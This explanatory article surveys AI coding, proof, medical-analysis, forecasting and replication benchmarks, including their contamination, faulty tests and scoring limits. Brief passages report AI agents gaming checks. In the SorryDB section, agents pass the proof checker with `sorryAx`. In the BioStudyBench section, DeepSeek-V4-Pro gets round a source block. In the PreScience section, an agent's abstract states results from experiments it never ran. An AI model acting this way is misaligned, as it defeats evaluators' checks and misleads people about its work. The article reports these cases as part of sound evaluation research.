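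One of OpenAI's examples comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django checks names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, so "maria" followed by a line break counts as valid. The human fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the name.

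A test that submits "maria" with a line break and expects a rejection will fail on the old code and pass on the new. Tests with ordinary names pass on both. A model could also solve the problem by adding a separate check for line breaks. That solution would pass the tests, but a comparison with the text of the human fix would have marked it wrong.

### From SWE-bench to live versions

Jimenez and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with SWE-bench. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, they took merged pull requests from popular repositories and kept those that were linked to issues and changed the tests. This produced 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. The selection is narrow, because more than half of the problems come from two projects. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) lists 850 from Django and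 386 from the algebra package SymPy.

Many of the problems had unclear descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers on each, and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Models can now solve almost all of these 500 problems. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), with 97.0%.

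Neither set receives new problems. Adding them is hard mainly because each problem needs a working environment, with the right versions of Python and of each library the project used at the time. People built these environments by hand for SWE-bench and for SWE-Gym, a similar dataset, where the work took more than 200 hours.

In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) automated this work at Microsoft. They started with 8,577 popular Python repositories and kept 2,609 that had enough activity and an open-source licence. For each candidate issue, an AI agent called RepoLaunch reads the project's installation instructions, chooses a basic system to start from, and installs software until the project's tests run. A second agent checks the result, and the program saves a copy of the environment.

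Old projects often fail to install because a library they depend on has changed. RepoLaunch avoids this by hiding every library version released after the date of the code. The pipeline then runs the tests several times and drops problems whose results vary.

The first release of Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, in May 2025, had 1,319 problems from 93 repositories, all based on issues from January 2024 or later. A month later, the benchmark had grown to 1,565 problems from 164 repositories. In September 2025, the team settled on adding 50 checked problems a month, according to the project page. The team has since added sets for other programming languages and for Windows.

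Two smaller subsets stay frozen to keep scores comparable and testing affordable. But like any static benchmark, they can end up in newer models' training data. Microsoft warned in December 2025 that Claude 4.5 might have been trained on the answers, because its knowledge cutoff was July 2025.

Users have also reported problems whose environments stopped working over time, so Microsoft suggests running the human-written fixes three times before a test and leaving out any problem whose fix fails. Two teams may therefore report scores on slightly different sets of problems.

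### Why scores are lower on the live sets

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live with the same harness and settings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models and harnesses had overfitted to the older benchmark.

But the new problems were also harder. The average human fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in about three files, compared with about 17 lines in a sample of 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Claude did much worse on larger fixes, solving 48% of the problems where the fix was under five lines in one file but less than 10% of those where it covered three or more files. The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified had also removed unclear problems, which the automated pipeline can't do as well.

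Zhang and colleagues split their problems by source to look for further evidence. Claude solved 23.0% of the 216 problems from projects that were already in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the 1,103 from other projects, even though the SWE-bench projects were larger. This fits their suspicion, but the first group is so small that a gap of four points could easily be chance. Claude also did not do noticeably worse on newer issues within the live set.

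### SWE-rebench: dating every problem

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, works on a larger scale. Its pipeline began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| Collect pull requests linked to issues | about 450,000 |
| Keep merged fixes that include tests, change 1 to 15 files and resolve a single issue | about 153,400 |
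| Build environments and run the tests before and after the fix | 21,336 problems from 3,468 repositories |

Most losses in the last stage come from failed installations. The installation instructions, which a language model writes, worked for at least one problem in only 31% of repositories. Most of the collection is meant for training models. Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), has 32,079 problems in 20 programming languages, none of them manually checked.

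For the benchmark, the team uses a small number of recent problems and runs every model five times, mostly in the same simple harness. It flags any score that includes an issue older than the model's release. This is stricter than using knowledge cutoffs, which usually fall months before release, and it leaves a model with no unflagged score on the day it comes out. For example, GPT-5.4 was released on March 5, 2026, so every issue in the February edition is older than the model.

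Even when an issue is new, a model could find the fix during the test. The fix is online, and a copy of the repository may include it in the record of later changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch runs the benchmark of that name with all history after the issue deleted and network access blocked. SWE-rebench turns off web search in the coding programs Codex and Claude Code. A third program, Junie, had no such switch, so the team checked its runs by hand.

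### The 2026 scores

The table compares SWE-rebench scores for the January 2026 edition, which had 48 problems, and the February 2026 edition, which had 57. The February figures and Kimi K2.5's January figure come from SWE-rebench. The other January figures come from the news site AI-Radar.

| Model or program | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
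| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

These are the same models a month apart, so the rise must come mainly from the benchmark. The February problems may have been easier, and the team had also removed a limit of 80 steps per problem, dropped the worked demonstrations from the prompt, and begun to supply the names of functions that the tests call directly.

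Claude Code may help separate these causes, because it uses its own harness and the first two changes didn't affect it. Its score rose by 5.5 points, while the others rose by 13 to 21. This suggests that the step limit and the demonstrations had lowered the other models' scores, although the editions are too small to be sure.

The ranking is also uncertain. SWE-rebench reports an error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this covers only variation between runs of the same 57 problems. A different set of 57 problems could easily move the score by 10 points. The top 20 entries in February all scored between 58.0% and 65.3%, a difference of about four problems.

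Larger editions would help, and the team's next one was larger, with 110 problems covering March, April and part of May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. A July update added Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. GLM-5.2 scored highest among the open-weight models in that update, with 62.9%, according to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*.

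Static sets are much closer to saturation than live ones. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a fixed set of 300 problems, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. Claude Fable 5.2 is a stronger model than GLM-5.2, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much harder the live problems are.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI said it dropped the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in its audit, and OpenAI reported material faults in 59.4% of them.

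The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix, like the test that required a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description never mentions. For example, one SymPy problem asks for a fix to a function that misses the root 0 when finding roots in modular arithmetic. The original pull request also fixed two other faults in the same function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

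OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which means it failed only 15 problems and solved at least 67 of the 82.

One explanation is that models have memorized the fixes, as OpenAI's contamination tests suggested. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

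A strong model might also guess what a test requires from the style of the surrounding code, so some of these problems may be more solvable than OpenAI's reviewers thought. Either way, a gain of a few points near the top of the scale is weak evidence of a model's ability to fix new bugs.

SWE-bench has not followed OpenAI, and its site still uses the Verified set for its default leaderboard. Some evidence also counters the criticism of the tests. In the maintainers' study described below, reviewers looked at 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable fix for only one issue.

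The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI chose the hardest problems, and its examples come from other projects. A fix that fails a faulty test can still be wrong for unrelated reasons. The maintainers were also strict, rejecting about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged.

### Faulty tests in newer benchmarks

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public problems broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken.

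Some of these tests were too lenient, checking so little of the requested behaviour that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores by passing bad fixes, while overly strict tests lower them by rejecting good ones.

Both kinds of fault arise because programmers write tests to check their own change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to consider every other way of solving the issue. Newly collected problems come with tests written the same way, so refreshing a benchmark doesn't remove the faults.

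SWE-rebench's rule against pull requests that resolve several issues would have excluded the SymPy problem, and supplying function names deals with cases like "get_annotation". But its automatic quality check is weak. The check uses a model that Badertdinov and colleagues trained on the engineers' labels from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether a problem's tests are fair and its description is clear. The model was right about the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. It was right about the descriptions 79% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving the more common label.

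### Would maintainers accept the fixes?

Even fair and thorough tests cover only part of what a project needs, since maintainers also care whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how much difference this makes. The researchers were Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

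Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 issues. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. The AI-written fixes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them.

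Maintainers accepted only 68% of the fixes that had actually been merged, so a model can't be expected to reach 100%. METR used that rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 31% after the adjustment. The gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate is 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

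Some fixes were sound but badly written. Others passed every test but broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't resolve the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR acknowledges several of the study's limits. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a pull request after comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files by hand, both of which helped the models. None of the models is recent, so the size of the gap may have changed.

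METR also estimated that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate is much less certain. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers included only models that had been the best available at their release.

A few benchmarks now try to score code quality directly. Snorkel AI (2026) reports both a basic rate for passing the tests on its Senior SWE-Bench and a "tasteful" rate that also accounts for bloated code and the project's conventions. In the July 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1%, compared with 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

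### SorryDB: proofs that nobody has finished

All of these benchmarks use problems that someone has already solved, so the answers can leak. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) instead collects unfinished proofs from projects in Lean, a language whose kernel checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians who translate a large result into Lean usually write the statements first and put the word `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and a contributor can fill the gap later.

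Each `sorry` becomes a problem, and the model has to supply the missing proof or proof step. A program inserts the model's answer, compiles the project, and checks that no `sorry` or equivalent trick remains at that point. This check needs no reference answer. Unlike ArXivLean, the benchmark doesn't need a model to translate statements from English, because people already wrote the formal statements for their own projects.

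By January 2026 the collection had 5,663 problems from 78 repositories. Letson and colleagues tested models on 1,000 of the newest problems, chosen to cover as many repositories as possible.

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | 7.8% |
| Lean's built-in automatic commands | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, best of 32 attempts | 20.5% |
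| Claude Opus 4.5, up to 16 attempts with error messages | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 16 attempts with error messages | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the same with a library search tool | 30.3% |
| At least one method | 35.7% |

Feedback made the biggest difference. The model solved more problems in 16 attempts when it could read Lean's error messages than in 32 independent attempts. The two models trained specifically for Lean proofs did poorly. The better one, Goedel Prover V2, solved only 11.3% with 32 attempts, perhaps because its training had focused on competition problems and older versions of Lean.

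One problem comes from a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement. A function is càdlàg if it is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left at every point. The task is to prove that if a function X is càdlàg, then so is the square of its length, ‖X‖². Squared length is continuous, so ‖X‖² is also continuous from the right, and if X approaches l from the left, then ‖X‖² approaches ‖l‖².

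Gemini with the search tool failed because it relied on a library theorem that doesn't exist. Without the tool, it solved the problem by working directly from the definition. Goedel Prover wrote an outline and put another `sorry` in each step.

Some of the 1,000 problems have already been solved. Teaching materials supplied 216 of them, and many of their exercises already have proofs in Lean's main library. Another 48 came from repositories of existing benchmark problems, which models may have seen in training. Success rates were higher on both groups than on the 562 problems from projects that formalize specific results.

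Some problems may have no solution, because an unfinished project can contain false statements. Nobody knows how many are false, since the statements haven't been proved yet, so a score of 30% could be far from the highest possible score or fairly close to it. Letson and colleagues suggest asking models to prove the negation of statements that remain unsolved.

Some agents got past the checking program with `sorryAx`, the internal axiom behind `sorry`, until the team added a script to detect this. The program also rejects some legitimate approaches because a model can't yet add its own lemmas or import further parts of the library.

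The team plans a new snapshot every six months and expects the problems to become harder, because mathematicians will use AI to fill the easy gaps themselves. Harder problems should delay saturation, but they also mean that a model may be considerably better than one that got the same score on an earlier snapshot.

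## New empirical studies, re-derived or predicted: BioStudyBench, PreScience and Proof of Time

Many medical studies use existing public datasets, such as national health surveys, to estimate how common a condition is or whether two things are linked. An AI agent can repeat such a study, and a program can compare its estimate with the published one. BioStudyBench, from October 2026, does this with 25 recent studies, and the best models match the published finding about 95% of the time. But the best of them also matches about half of the findings without seeing any data, because many medical findings are easy to guess. Three other projects, PreScience, Proof of Time and EvalCast, test prediction directly by asking models to forecast later research.

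### From 404,019 records to 25 tasks

For *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) started with records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, that first became public between July and September 2026. The latest knowledge cutoff among the eight models they tested is June 2026.

| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| Collect PubMed records | 404,019 records |
| Keep studies of obtainable public data with one claim that a program can score | 2,131 studies |
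| Screen out findings that are easy to guess or hard to score fairly | 35 studies |
| Exclude studies on scientific grounds | 33 studies |
| Keep studies whose data the team could access | 25 tasks |

About one record in 16,000 becomes a task. GPT-6 Luna did most of the early sorting by reading each record and rejecting studies that gathered new data or had no single main result. The team also dropped 95 candidates that had already appeared as preprints.

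The later screening favours simple, conventional analyses. The screening model must judge whether two competent analysts with the same file would reach the same conclusion, and it must reject most results that depend on subgroups, machine learning or complicated causal methods. It is also told to "reward clean reproducible measurement, not clinical importance". Eight of the 25 tasks use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Others use hospital accounts, death records or reports of drug side effects.

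### Finding the data and reporting an estimate

In one task, an agent has to find out whether US adults with less magnesium in their blood have more symptoms of depression. It gets the name of the dataset, a format for its answer and a question that doesn't hint at the result. It then has to download the raw survey files, read the codebooks, combine the relevant records, weight them so that the sample represents the population, choose a statistical method and report an estimate. It has 90 minutes and up to 300 turns.

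The source paper reports an odds ratio of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.83 to 1.03. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no association, the paper concludes that there is no significant association.

Twelve tasks, including this one, require the direction of an association and whether it is statistically significant. The other 13 require a number, which passes if it lies within the paper's 95% confidence interval. A program scores the answers, which avoids the mistakes a model judge could make.

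The confidence interval is a convenient tolerance, but it is much stricter for some studies than for others. The screening instructions describe a study that estimated hepatitis C prevalence in a group of men at 3.5%, with an interval from 1.9% to 5.7%. Any answer in that threefold range would pass. A very large study might have an interval so narrow that an agent would fail by making one different choice about a variable. The interval reflects uncertainty from sampling people, but the agent analyses the same people as the paper did, so a sound repetition should usually come much closer to the published estimate than a wide interval requires.

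### Keeping the published answer out of reach

Agents need to search the literature for definitions and methods, but an ordinary search could lead them to the source paper. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such leaks with SciConBench, in which agents write the conclusions of systematic reviews. Blocking the original review and all later publications lowered scores by 0.020 to 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the block in place, the best agent scored only 0.337. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the block by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from a literature database. The team has since closed this loophole.

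Search engines let users exclude recent pages, but these filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the chosen date. One such page, a missile database, first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Pages with strong leaks cut a model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.24, close to the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, to 0.11.

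BioStudyBench therefore turns off web search and lets agents reach only approved data and software sites. Separate tools search PubMed and other scientific databases, filter by date, block the source paper and remove links to later papers that cite it. They also recheck the date of each result, because some databases enter January 1 when they don't know the exact date. In 17,429 tool calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff.

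That count can't rule out leaks, because it relies on the reported dates. El Lahib and colleagues found a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned events from 2023. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted source could still contain an answer.

### What models score without any data

The most useful part of BioStudyBench is its no-data control, in which the model gets the same question and answer format but no tools or data, and has to predict every value from prior knowledge. Each model attempted all 25 tasks three times with data and three times without.

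| Model | Without data | With data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 47 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 51 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32 |

The control shows that GPT-6 Astra could have passed about half the tasks by guessing, so its score of 94.7% doesn't establish that it can carry out nearly all of these analyses. The large gains are good evidence that the models use the data, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking the models' analytical skill. GLM 5.3 gained more than GPT-6 Astra largely because it had more room to improve.

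An agent with data can also guess when its analysis fails, so some of the passes with data may be guesses. GPT-6 Luna couldn't retrieve the death records for one task, so it declined to give an estimate and failed. It might have passed with a guess, but the scoring gives no credit for admitting that an analysis failed.

### Why so many findings are predictable

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol only the question from each of the 2,131 candidate studies. In 85% of cases, the model reported no knowledge of the finding. Yet it matched the direction and significance of 83% of the findings that reported an effect. Its numerical guesses fell within the paper's confidence interval 52% of the time.

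Memory of the papers is an unlikely explanation, since all of them appeared after the model's cutoff. Even among the findings it labeled as unknown to it, the model matched 81% of the non-null ones. A benchmark can therefore be free of contamination and still contain questions that need no new research. For example, a model can use general medical knowledge to answer whether frail people in some survey die sooner than others.

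Published findings are also heavily skewed towards positive results. Among the candidate studies with a direction to compare, 1,673 reported an effect and only 101 reported none. A model that always predicts an effect will usually be right that there is one, and only has to choose its direction. GPT-6 Sol mostly did this, and it matched just 16% of the null findings. Looking at the data matters most in those cases, and a test with few of them provides little evidence about whether a model would notice that an expected effect is missing.

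NHANES papers are especially predictable. GPT-6 Sol matched 87% of their non-null findings, compared with 62% for genetic studies that use inherited variants to investigate causes. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid increase in NHANES papers that each link one factor to one condition. Its search found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. A model trained on hundreds of such papers can predict the next one's findings fairly well.

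### What the recall screen does to the sample

Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol's guesses to screen out findings that a model could predict or recall. The screening instructions barred a study from the top rating if the model had correctly guessed the direction and significance of its result, or had guessed a number within its confidence interval. They also favoured null results, unusual pairings and figures that nobody is likely to remember.

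This makes the test harder to pass by guessing, but it also makes the 25 tasks less typical of medical research. Models without the data would probably score higher on a random sample of the 2,131 studies. The screen may also select mistaken papers, since a result that contradicts earlier knowledge is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it. MathArena had a similar difficulty when it selected problems that strong models failed, and had to discard half of them.

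The screen is also incomplete because it relied on the guesses of one model, which isn't among the eight in the main test. Those eight still passed 24% to 51% of the tasks without data, so the control is still needed after screening.

### Twenty-five tasks are very few

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error is

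√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.947 and n = 25, this gives about 0.045, or 4.5 points. The published margin for GPT-6 Astra is smaller, at 2.3 points, because it covers only variation between runs on the same tasks, as SWE-rebench's does.

Adding two standard errors to this score gives an upper limit above 100%, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol's score on ArXivMath. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better near 100%, gives roughly 79% to 99%.

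The top three models therefore cannot be ranked, and they have little room left to improve. The benefit of having data is much clearer, since GPT-6 Astra's 44-point gain is several times larger than the sampling error.

### Matching a paper is not the same as being right

Two sound analyses of the same data can give different answers. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, and 74% reached the original conclusion. Disagreement should be rarer in BioStudyBench, which selects questions with a conventional method of analysis, but it still occurs.

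The source paper for one task found that non-profit hospitals spend a median of 17.9% of their costs on administration. GLM 5.3 used costs from before an accounting adjustment and answered 20.4%. It also gave an alternative of 17.4%, using adjusted costs, but only the main answer counted. The paper had left which costs to use open to interpretation, so the failure doesn't show that the model can't analyse hospital accounts.

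The paper behind a task can also be wrong. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 NHANES papers that each reported a significant association with depression. When they corrected for the number of factors researchers had tested on the same survey, 15 of the 28 associations were no longer significant. If a task were built from one of those 15, an agent that repeated the original analysis would pass, while one that made the correction could fail.

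A model can do the right analysis and still fail on a technicality. On the magnesium question, GLM 5.3 got an odds ratio of 0.922 with an interval from 0.828 to 1.025, almost exactly the paper's result. It correctly reported no significant association in its written report, but it entered "negative" in the direction field, so the program marked it wrong. A faulty analysis can also produce an acceptable number by luck.

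### PreScience: writing the abstract of a future paper

The no-data control measures prediction to separate it from analysis, while other benchmarks test prediction as a skill in its own right. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents seven forecasting tasks built from 98,000 AI papers that appeared between October 2023 and September 2025. In the main task, a model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a new paper, and must write the new paper's title and abstract.

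GPT-5 compares the result with the real abstract and gives it a score from 1 to 10, using examples of each level of similarity. This method, called LACER, agrees with expert rankings nearly as well as experts agree with one another.

| Text compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o's prediction | 4.71 |
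| GPT-5's prediction | 5.64 |
| Prediction by a GPT-5 agent that can search earlier papers | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Copying one of the supplied abstracts would score 4.31, only about 1.3 points below GPT-5's score. GPT-5 also judges its own predictions, although Ajith and colleagues found similar rankings with other judges.

A paper from September 2025 identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether a question is answerable from a given text. GPT-4o scored 4 for predicting a general framework for questions with false assumptions. The GPT-5 agent scored 9 for predicting "answerability directions" that could make a model decline unanswerable questions.

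That is an impressive match, but the list of earlier papers contained strong hints. It included work on unanswerable questions and on how models represent truth, and combining those topics was a large part of the human researchers' idea. When systems had to predict the influential papers from the authors' names and earlier literature, the best score was only 0.15 on a ranking scale where 1 is perfect.

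The agent's abstract also reports experimental results, although the agent ran no experiments. LACER gives credit for describing the right result, even if the model has no evidence for it.

Ajith and colleagues then combined several forecasting systems to generate a year of imaginary papers. These were less varied than real papers from the same period, and later ones increasingly resembled earlier ones. This suggests that a system that predicts individual papers fairly well can still be a poor source of new ideas.

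### Proof of Time: citations, awards and careers

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what happens to research after it appears. It gives models a fixed collection of evidence and blocks internet access. For most models, the evidence dates from before January 2025. Models can answer directly or work as agents that search the collection and run code. An answer counts only if it matches the outcome exactly.

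| Subject | What the model predicts | Effect of working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of four papers will have the most citations, their order, or a paper's citation range | Accuracy rises by about 10 points |
| Awards | Which of four levels of recognition a conference gives a paper | Little change |
| Researchers | A professor's next field, or which new paper is theirs | Accuracy rises from near zero to about two-thirds |
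| AI benchmarks | Which 20-point range a model's score will fall in | Little change, as accuracy is already high |

With up to 50 steps, the best of the 11 models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 55.8% of all answers right. This average combines very different skills. The large gain on questions about researchers probably comes from reading their publication lists, which models answering directly didn't have. Matching a professor to a new paper on a familiar subject takes little insight into where science is heading.

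The award task comes closest to judging the quality of research, and models did badly on it. The highest accuracy on the 122 papers from 2025 was 33.6%, while random guessing among the four levels would average 25%. With that many papers, the standard error is about 4 points, so the best of the 11 models would probably score above 25% even if they all guessed at random. Award committees may also disagree about quality, which would limit how well anyone could do.

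Citations are an imperfect measure too. Ye and colleagues counted them in November 2025 for papers published that year, so the counts reflect early attention more than lasting influence.

A correct answer doesn't always come from good reasoning. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro review the records of 630 runs with correct answers, and it flagged luck or guesswork in 43% of them. That figure depends on a model's judgement, but some luck is inevitable when many questions have only four or five possible answers.

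### Predicting 79 benchmark results before they were searchable

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower kind of forecast. Its dataset, EvalCast, describes AI benchmarks without giving their names or results. A model reads a description and predicts GPT-4's or GPT-4o's score on that benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 100.

When the researchers first let GPT-5 search the web, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable. They therefore also ran a test on 79 results from 52 newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. They excluded any prediction for which the model had retrieved the source paper.

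GPT-5 with web search was wrong by 14.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 points for always guessing the average score. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Without search, the average error was 15.0 points and the correlation was 0.74, so searching for related work helped only slightly.

Predictions with an error of 14 points are too imprecise for choosing between two similar models, but they may still help researchers see that a planned benchmark will be far too easy or too hard. Some of the success probably comes from obvious clues, such as the number of answer options. When Park and colleagues changed only that number in 50 descriptions, from 2 up to 20, GPT-5's predicted scores fell by an average of 15.6 points.

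People also find the task difficult. Seven PhD students made 140 predictions from descriptions in the main dataset and were off by 19.6 points on average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions, but seven students are too few to represent experts in general.

### Prediction and analysis as research skills

A reliable forecast could save months of laboratory work by helping researchers decide which studies to run. But analysis provides evidence for the result, and other researchers can't check a forecast the way they can check data and code.

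For a model's predictions to be useful in planning, its confidence also has to indicate which ones are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence.

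These scores are much lower than GPT-6 Sol's 83% on medical findings, partly because many of the questions ask for a specific value or explanation instead of a direction. The models were also older, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In EvalCast, by contrast, GPT-5 was more accurate when it was more confident. Its average error fell to 9.3 points on the 23 predictions in which its confidence was above 50%.

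Training can improve prediction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. They performed at least as well as GPT-5 in fields outside their training. However, a model trained on past results may favour ideas that resemble past successes, though unexpected results are often the most valuable.

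In BioStudyBench, each model corrected between 69% and 84% of its wrong guesses when given access to data, and rarely replaced a correct guess with a wrong one. These correction rates are lower than the best models' pass rates, but they are better evidence of analytical ability because they leave out the findings that a model had already guessed correctly.

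## Machine-learning papers as research tasks: PaperBench, FIRE-Bench and ResearchGym

In BioStudyBench, agents work with data that someone else collected. In machine learning, agents can also run the experiments, because these need only code, data and computing time. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate a paper's results from its text. In FIRE-Bench, they try to rediscover a paper's finding from the research question alone, and in ResearchGym, they try to beat the older methods that a paper improved on. Agents did poorly on all three, but the published scores come mostly from models from 2024 and 2025. In tests from autumn 2026, the best agents sometimes beat human-built systems.

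### PaperBench: replicating a paper from its text

In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors but may not look at their code. It must write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments. The researchers then run this script on a fresh machine, which makes it harder for the agent to pass off copied numbers as results.

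A replication can succeed in part, so each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This branches into individual contributions, then experiments, and finally requirements so specific that an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements in total. Some cover whether the code is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's.

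Each lowest-level requirement passes or fails, and the score of every branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions, the first weighted three times as heavily as the second. An agent that earns 60% on the first and nothing on the second scores 0.75 × 60% = 45%. An agent can earn points for correct code without reproducing any results, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that it replicated a fifth of the papers.

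Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks each requirement separately. Starace and colleagues compared its decisions with human grades on attempts at five papers. The judge matched 83% of the human grades, compared with 48% for random grading, and cost about $66 per attempt. The larger o1 was one percentage point more accurate and cost $830 per attempt.

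The weakest model scored only 2.6%, so the judge must rarely give credit for missing work. The judge's errors are probably mostly on partly correct attempts, which matter most for the stronger models.

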